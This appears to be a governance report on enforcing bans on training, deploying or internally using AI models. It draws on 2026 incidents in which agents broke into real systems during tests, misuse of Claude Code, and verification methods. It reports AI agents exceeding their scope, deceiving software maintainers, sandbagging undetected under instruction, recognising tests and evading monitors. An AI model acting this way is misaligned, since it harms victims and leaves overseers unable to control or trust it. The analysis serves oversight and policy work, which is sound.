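The last column makes the training ban look better than it is, because a model that is never created cannot do anything. A ban on the propensity to intrude would have been much harder to apply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI discovered this afterwards, using improved monitoring. Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the cause of its behaviour and found no single cause.

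The delays also matter for a deployment ban. Anthropic had already published its safety report on Mythos 5 when it discovered that the model had attacked a real company before release. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything so serious, so a regulator relying on the same checks would probably have approved the model.

### Harm done through released models

Released models have also caused serious harm, often intended by the people using them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The group had presented the attack to the model as defensive work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the operation. It had detected the campaign in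 mid-September, about two months before it told the public.

This case supports a deployment ban because the spies depended on a product Anthropic had made available to them. But a regulator would have refused permission to release it only if its examiners had tried a similar deception. The campaign's aims were also worse than those of any of the 2026 break-ins described above. OpenAI's agents broke in to get answers to a test and had no use for Hugging Face's secrets once it was over, whereas a spy can use stolen information for years.

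Public access also allows harms that have little to do with a model's own tendencies. According to the security news site The Hacker News, Google sued a Chinese network in June 2026, accusing it of using Gemini in a text-message fraud aimed at Americans. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a suit alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. Neither kind of harm could reach many people if the model stayed inside a company.

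A model in outsiders' hands can also start hacking without being told to. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for answers to problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the test, for administrators' credentials and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch AI could not confirm this. If Trajectory Labs is right, the behaviour was much the same as in the July attack, but an outside customer was using the model, so a deployment ban would have covered it.

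Release also gives more would-be criminals access to a model. If one user in a million wants to commit a crime with it, a product with 100 million users has 100 would-be criminals, while a company with a few thousand employees probably has none. But developers test models without the safeguards they put on products. OpenAI reran the kind of test that led to the July attack and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. At that rate, customers would have to give the product more than a hundred times as many comparable tasks to cause as many break-ins. A popular product easily gets that much more use, though few customers give it hacking exercises that may have no solution. The figure is also weak evidence about use by criminals, who try to get around the safeguards.

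### Whether secure testing would be enough

Supporters of a deployment ban can reply that harm before release shows only that testing was careless. When a virus escapes from a laboratory, governments usually tighten containment rules rather than ban virology.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* takes a similar view. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That objection may help OpenAI in court, but it also suggests that one company's poor habits don't fully explain the attack.

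The companies' own findings give the reply some support. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both companies are judging in hindsight and have an interest in the answer, but their claims are plausible. The most serious Anthropic cases lasted many hours without anyone watching.

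OpenAI's experience also shows how hard it is to secure a test environment. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. It fixed the faults it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the internet again. The September episode came after a much larger effort to improve security. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation. Another system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Models that are better at finding security flaws will also be better at finding them in the test environment, so a standard that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

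Secure testing would also not remove the propensity. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 attack to make it clearer that the target was real and found that the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In a replica of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of trials. A secure test would have protected the victims, but the model would still have had the same fault when it reached customers.

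Even so, these findings support rules on how developers train and test more strongly than they support a ban on training. The newer models did better, and Anthropic has some evidence that further training on good behaviour was the reason. Enforcing a training ban by testing checkpoints would also require many more hacking tests, on less finished models, and most of these break-ins happened during such tests. Developers would need to contain their own training runs too, since OpenAI's agents first used other people's logins during training.

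By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint still in use. This detail does favour a training ban, because it fits METR's argument that a model is hard to get rid of once it exists.

### What a few self-reported cases can show

The attack on Hugging Face is enough on its own to refute the claim that only outside users cause harm. It is well documented, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

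The cases cannot show how often such harm happens. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. According to Cross, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two figures measure different things, since an unauthorised action may be much less serious than a break-in. Both also depend on what the testers asked the models to do.

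The cases are not independent either. After the first disclosures, by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Google's and Meta's cases seem to strengthen the evidence for one, but Irregular supplied both companies' tests, as it did Anthropic's, and said that the same problem had affected several AI companies. The cases show that different companies' models will attack real targets when given the chance, but they are weaker evidence that each company's security is bad.

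Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic looked hard and published a fourth case that nobody else had noticed, so its record now appears worse than that of a company that never looked. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell. The record of harm through released models is also incomplete, because developers catch only some of the people who misuse their products.

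METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the model tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to study its four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

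In every case with a known setting, the model was in training or taking a test, not doing its developer's ordinary work, such as writing code for a successor. Most of the tests were of hacking. The evidence that everyday internal use is dangerous is therefore indirect. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as its four. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's models, but the search relied largely on Claude to judge the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

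## What outsiders can check in a released model

To prove that a company in another country has broken a deployment ban, a government or an independent tester has to find the product, get access to it, test it, and show both that the forbidden behaviour occurred and that customers are using the version it tested. A public release is easy to find, as supporters of deployment bans say, but the later steps are harder, and some of them depend on the developer's help.

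### From finding a product to proving a breach

All nine AI providers that Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined in *Silent Updates* list numbered or dated versions of their models in their APIs, so a tester can see which versions are available without asking anyone.

A tester can usually open an account like any other customer, but the contract may forbid the test. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through broader clauses against competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under one of these broader clauses, and according to news reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. A government could ignore these terms, or a treaty could override them, but a university laboratory might not want to risk losing its account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for governance,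 auditing or academic research.

To test a red line on computer intrusion, the tester also needs a situation in which the model could break in without permission, and computers it can attack without hurting anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes such a simulation, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI gave the model a security exercise with a limited scope and watched whether it attacked software outside that scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

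The tester runs the simulated network and keeps its logs, so evidence that an attack took place doesn't depend on the developer. Whether the model had permission is easier to dispute. Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Those later attacks would be better evidence in an enforcement case, because a developer could blame the earlier ones on unclear instructions.

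AISI's July test, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, shows why the wording of a test prompt matters. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, while AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. If a prompt lists only some permitted targets and some forbidden ones, a developer can dispute whether the model was allowed to access anything on neither list. A treaty inspector would do better to list what the model may access and forbid everything else.

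### How many runs a tester needs

A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so one clean run proves little. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs that figure to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs 9 runs at Astra's rate of 29.2%, 47 at GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, and about 3,000 if the behaviour appears in 0.1% of runs. When the rate is low, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

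Tests of other kinds of misbehaviour have produced rates across this whole range. AISI measured how often five models broke the rules of its hacking exercises, for instance by using a forbidden shortcut. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Rates were far lower in OpenAI's simulation of its own programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one of the flagged cases, Astra took a service's login details and used them to read Slack messages.

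| Model and behaviour | Measured rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: simulated supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4: cheating in hacking exercises | 14.1% | 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview: cheating in hacking exercises | 7.8% | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: serious flag in simulated programming work | 0.13% | About 2,200 |
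| GPT-6 Astra: serious flag in simulated programming work | 0.06% | About 4,800 |

The last two rows assume that each flag came from a different task. The two simulations also rank the models in opposite orders. Astra did much worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and about twice as well in OpenAI's. Both results may be correct, since one test gave the models an opportunity to attack and the other consisted mostly of routine work. But if a treaty set a maximum rate without naming the test, each side could cite whichever result suited it.

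A tester also learns little about other scenarios from 47 runs of the same one. If all 47 are clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate in that scenario is below about 6.3%, which may be far too high for a red line. Engineers typically aim for a failure chance of around one in a billion in a system that could cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that no known method can demonstrate this through black-box tests alone (tests that examine only inputs and outputs). By the formula above, demonstrating it would take about three billion clean runs.

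Long tests can be expensive. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 47 runs would cost about $7,900, 3,000 runs about $500,000, and three billion runs about $500 billion.

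A government can prove a breach with outside tests much more easily than a developer can prove compliance. If the rule is that a system must never do something, one well-documented run in which it does so is enough to prove a breach, while clean runs only reduce the maximum rate at which it might happen. A tester with a small computing budget is also likely to miss dangerous behaviour. AISI has found that raising an agent's computation limit changes its measured capability, and a tester who had stopped each Zero Energy run at ten million tokens would probably have concluded that the network was safe.

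### Safeguards that an ordinary tester cannot remove

AISI obtained its 29.2% figure with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These separate programs look for hacking in the model's activity and block it, and ordinary customers cannot turn them off. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to stop this behaviour. The Zero Energy tests also ran without safeguards. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that customers could not buy the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI tested in July.

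A foreign government with only a customer's account would therefore get a different result. If the safeguards stop 99 out of every 100 attacks, the visible rate falls from 29.2% to 0.29%, and the tester needs about 1,000 runs instead of 9. OpenAI's rerun of its July test under ChatGPT's normal settings suggests such a reduction is plausible.

The tester might see better behaviour than other customers do, because Astra can refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged, and someone who submits hundreds of hacking exercises is likely to be flagged. The tester could spread the work over many accounts, but OpenAI might close them for that reason alone.

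AISI's figure measures what the underlying model tends to do in that simulation, which matters most if users can bypass the safeguards. A deployment ban applies to the system customers use, so the figure does not show that OpenAI's product would have breached such a ban.

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the product on sale has stricter protections against high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wants wider access (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). There are other reasons to be cautious about the results, since the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But to learn how much the product's safeguards reduce the danger, a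 government would have to test the same model with and without them, and only OpenAI can arrange that.

AISI gets this access because developers choose to cooperate. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article by the Brussels policy institute CEPS. A government on bad terms with the developer's home country could expect less cooperation. A treaty would have to give inspectors a right to test models without their safeguards, and companies would reasonably worry about handing foreign officials a working hacking tool.

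### Whether customers are using the tested model

Even with full access, a tester examines a model only on particular days. Developers keep changing their products afterwards, often for good reasons such as blocking a newly discovered trick. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users see and that the company does not disclose. Such an update may change the model itself, the filters, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

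Abraham and Bucknall tried to link each of the nine providers' latest safety reports to the model customers were using, but could not fully do so for any of them. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not specify there which of these it tested. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version and states that it tested the final one. But for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score among several internal versions, and outsiders cannot confirm that its API serves the model in the report. One person did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence.

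A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek released ten successive versions under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. None of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot discloses exactly which version the chatbot uses. The same model may also behave differently when another company hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 by default that OpenAI's API does not.

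Outsiders can detect many changes to a model cheaply when its API returns log probabilities. For each token it produces, a model calculates the probability of every possible token, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team tracked 189 services for more than four months and found several likely changes, including nine in 14 services run by the hosting company Fireworks.

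However, only 23% of the services accessible through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a tiny change to the model alters how often it gives each one. Both methods can alert an inspector that something has changed and a new test may be due, but new chips or software can trigger the alert as well as a new model.

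Outsiders find it harder to establish which model is answering. Most research on this concerns companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model to save money, but a developer evading a ban might make a similar substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed version of itself. Asking the model to identify itself also worked badly, because a hidden instruction could make it give another name.

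In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a better method for checking whether a provider is using the model it claims to use. The auditor runs a copy of that model and measures how likely the copy would be to produce each of the provider's replies. A provider's ordinary settings shift these measurements together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and then counts the replies that are still unusually unlikely. In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in API charges gave at least a 69% chance of detecting that a provider was sending a tenth of its traffic to another model. The method wrongly flagged honest providers in no more than 6.9% of audits, except when they used unusual settings such as heavily compressed models or their own hidden instructions.

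Two of the method's limits matter a great deal for a deployment ban. The auditor needs the claimed model's parameters, which developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra do not give out. The method also nearly failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. For long replies, the chance of detection never rose above 7%, however many requests the auditor sent. A company trying to evade a ban would probably substitute a similarly close relative of the approved model.

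Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognises an auditor's questions and uses the genuine model only for those. A developer could similarly show inspectors a permitted version while customers used a forbidden one. Inspectors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and everyday prompts, but a hacking exercise is difficult to disguise as everyday work.

A content hash, a short code calculated from a file, would help because in practice any alteration to the file changes the code. Replicate, a hosting company, already labels each deployed model with one, so a tester who records the code can return later to the same version. For a closed model, the developer would still have to prove that it was running the file with the approved hash for its customers. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware, where a chip runs the model in a protected area and certifies what it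 ran. Providers would have to adopt this hardware, and the certificate would also need to cover the filters and hidden instructions. Without such a system, a government that doubted the developer would have to inspect its servers.

### Releases that few people can see

Testers can do all of this only if they can find a product and buy it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced this, so other governments knew that the model existed, but they could not examine it themselves. They had to rely on Anthropic, its partners and AISI, which published its own evaluation. Another company could supply a few partners under confidentiality agreements without announcing it. This would breach a deployment ban just as a public launch would, but outsiders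 might learn of it only through a leak.

A developer can also sell one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public as a more heavily protected version of Mythos, and later offered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as another such pair. Tests of Fable 5.1 show what the public can do with the model, but are poor evidence of what approved users can do with Mythos 5.1. An inspector would have to test both products and find out how many customers had the less protected one and how Anthropic chose them.

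The developer's own government may know far more about a model than other governments do. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the US government was among Astra's first testers and helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. CEPS reports that the same government ordered Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release, citing a claimed way to bypass its safeguards, and that Europe had no say. Any other government that doubted the claim would have had no product left to test.

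A company could supply a model only to its own country's intelligence services, with no advertisement, public API or account that a foreign tester could open. Even if the treaty forbade this, outsiders would have about as little evidence of it as of internal use. Deployment is therefore observable for public products, but much less so for the users a rival state would worry about most.

### Models that recognise a test

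Models sometimes behave differently when there are signs of a test, which AISI called the main limitation of its Astra results. The measured rate could be too low, because a model might follow the rules more carefully in what looks like a test. It could also be too high, because a model might attack more freely when the targets look simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in Anthropic's experiments. AISI judged it possible that Astra would attempt similar attacks outside a simulation, but the 29.2% rate it measured is not an estimate of how often that would happen.

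Testers find it hard to remove every clue. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran an AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly in tests without giving itself away, the company's monitors failed to notice. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. A tester therefore could not rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal such behaviour. These results show what Astra can do under instruction, but are not evidence that it does so unasked.

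*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) explains that tests reveal little about how a model will behave in use if its behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in tests and common in use. The paper compares this to testing a self-driving car almost entirely in dry weather and selling it to someone who always drives in snow. Suppose the feature appears in one test run in 1,000 and in every real task, and the model always breaks in when the feature is present. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, even though the model would break in during every task a customer gave it.

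Running the same test more times will not solve this. Testers can make the simulations more realistic or recreate the circumstances of real incidents. AISI considers recreating incidents a valuable way to find such failures, but acknowledges that it finds only the kinds that earlier models have already shown. If the tests missed a failure, customers would probably be the first to encounter it.

### What open weights add

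Testers who have the model's parameters can run it as often as their own chips allow, without a contract, filters or flagged accounts. They can hash the file to confirm that they are always testing the same version. They can read all the log probabilities and the model's full written reasoning, and they can train away its refusals to see what behaviour remains. Two hostile governments could repeat each other's tests on identical copies, which would largely end disputes over who tested what. The model may still detect that it is being tested.

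| | Customer's access through an API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the test | The developer can refuse, flag or close the account | The tester |
| Safeguards | In place, and the tester cannot remove them | The tester can remove them |
| Same version every time | Only the developer knows | Yes, confirmed by a hash |
| If the test finds a breach | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

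Outsiders get a model's parameters only when it is too late for a ban to prevent the release. Italy acted within 72 hours when it banned DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but the parameters remained free to download, as CEPS points out. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. If they had found that it was ahead, they could have warned people but not withdrawn the model.

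A treaty could require developers to hand over a model's parameters for testing before publication, but this would depend on the cooperation of developers in every country that produces such models. CEPS would put obligations on the platforms that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. A platform could hold back a new model until an examiner had cleared it. This would catch most ordinary releases, though a determined developer could still share the model over file-sharing networks.

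Governments would have limited time to set this up. In an evaluation of hacking skill, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model will be available within about half a year in an open model, which, unlike a closed one, can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

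## What outsiders can check in training and internal use

Outsiders can test a released model by buying access to it. They can't do this with a model that is still in training or that only its developer's staff use, so a government that wants to enforce a training ban or an internal-use ban has to start with the hardware. AI chips are easier to track than anything else a developer needs, because only a few companies make them, they fill whole buildings and they have few other uses. Electricity is harder to track because it has many other uses, and a new training method or a copied model is harder to track because it takes up almost no space.

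### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025 by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors first check that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is and complies with the agreement. They then check that nobody is doing a large amount of computing without declaring it.

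A developer could cheat on the first check by lying about what its chips were doing, for example by passing off a training run as work for customers. It could also describe a forbidden activity truthfully and hope nobody notices. It could cheat on the second check by doing undeclared work on chips the inspectors know about, or by using hidden chips. A developer that cheats will choose whichever of these four routes is least likely to be detected, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its defence against that route.

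Developers would have to declare their large clusters of chips and the models, code and data they used on them. No company would simply hand this material to a foreign government. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the material only for a program that both sides have approved and gives the inspectors only the result. AISI has piloted a version of this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the confidential computing products now on sale.

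The scheme covers only large-scale work, defined as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. It exempts smaller projects, partly to limit government intrusion.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so governments could combine several in case one failed.

The first layer uses features built into the chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software. That software can log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key, so inspectors can tell if anyone has altered it. This layer would give inspectors a more detailed view than any other, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and be sure that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

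The second layer is network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so inspectors could compare this traffic with the work the developer declared.

The third layer uses analogue sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how heavily the chips were used. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers they trust to confirm that it gives the declared results, then add up how much computing all the declared work needed. If 1,000 chips ran at full power for 30 days and the declared work accounts for only 20 of those days, the developer has to explain what the chips did for the other ten.

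The other three layers depend on people. Employees can report a violation, inspectors can interview staff and compare their accounts, and intelligence agencies can use spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Which code, model and data ran on each chip | Some features are on sale but not secure enough | Old chips may need replacing |
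| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs development, but could suit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Whether the declared work explains how hard the chips worked | Needs development, but could suit existing chips | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
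| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon | Some people lie well, and governments could abuse lie detectors |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find out | Already exists | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The methods that would give inspectors the most detail are therefore the least ready. Governments could use other methods soon, and these have long-standing precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against a developer determined to cheat.

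### How soon the technology could work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the methods it reviewed needed years of research. Inspectors could use some methods at once, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Engineers could probably design and test, in less than two years, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. MIRI's draft treaty is harsher and would require a data centre to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing.

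*Verification for International AI Governance* is a longer study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, published by the University of Oxford's Martin School. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This holds even under their deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their plan requires monitoring hardware installed in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run the checks. They expect less from national intelligence than Baker and colleagues do, because a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing.

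The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because their authors overlap. Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher to both the Oxford study and the 2024 review. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more sceptical and argues that the difficulties of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

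In 2026 researchers began to produce more detailed designs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, combines network taps with repeated computation. Each side would repeat the declared work on computers it trusts, so the two sides would not need a data centre that both trust. They would then compare the results under agreed secrecy rules.

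Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test bed where engineers fit monitoring devices to racks of Nvidia H100 chips and a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo favours more work of this kind, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat. Published failures would still be useful, because a rival state would look for the same weaknesses.

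*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on verification technology as a small group of engineers. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. How much confidence a government needs is partly a political question, as an article in War on the Rocks argues from the history of the nuclear test-ban talks.

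### Knowing the code without knowing the behaviour

If all six layers worked perfectly, inspectors would know how much computing a developer had used and which code, data and models had run on its chips. That information would be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule against models that break into computers without being asked. Even if inspectors repeated the entire run and got exactly the same parameters, they would still have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

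Scher and Thiergart suggest running this test inside a protected area of the chip, where inspectors could confirm that the model under test is the one the developer trained or uses. That would solve a problem outsiders have with released models, which developers can change without notice. But the inspectors would still need a good test, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluating models is in its early stages.

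Confidentiality makes behaviour harder to test. A confidential check can protect a developer's secrets by reporting only "pass" or "fail", which is enough for a count of FLOP. After a hacking test, however, the two sides may disagree about whether the model had permission to attack, as they easily could have over AISI's first simulation with GPT-6 Astra. To settle the dispute, someone would have to read the instructions and the record of what the model did. Baker and colleagues think people or AI agents might be able to question a model interactively under confidentiality protections, but warn that letting people do so would put more secrets at risk.

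It is also unclear who would carry out the test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models and no Chinese body is clearly empowered to assess frontier risks. Existing treaty bodies do not fill this gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons wants AI companies to work with it, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, it cannot make them submit their evaluations for review.

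### How many chips a violation needs

In training, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40% of its theoretical maximum. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, would take 1,000 chips

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

which is about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years. The table gives the times for other kinds of training at the same speed.

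| Work | FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | 10²⁶ | 8 years | 495 years |
| Run at the limit in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| Substantial post-training | 10²² | 7 hours | 18 days |
| Removing a model's refusals | 10²⁰ | 4 minutes | 4 hours |

A developer would need 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts of power to finish the largest of these runs in 29 days. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice a site that large, though they might not know what it was being used for. A thousand chips and their servers draw a little over a megawatt. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which together draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers.

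MIRI chose sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, as the largest cluster that could stay outside monitored facilities. A developer evading the limit could buy 63 such clusters, with slightly more than 1,000 chips in total, for about $31 million. If the developer could link the clusters over the internet without losing much speed, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month without any single site exceeding the limit. This is why the pessimistic assumption in the Oxford study matters. Scher and Thiergart would address this danger by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since the developer would still have to buy 1,000 chips from somebody.

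A developer could also hide a run inside a large legal data centre. Suppose the sensors at a site with 100,000 chips can account for its computing to within 5%. The unexplained 5% could be the work of 5,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. The system Baker and colleagues describe is not designed to catch a run that small. A run near the bottom of what they call large-scale, with 2,000 chips working for two months, would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their methods are therefore better suited to a limit close to the frontier than to MIRI's much lower one.

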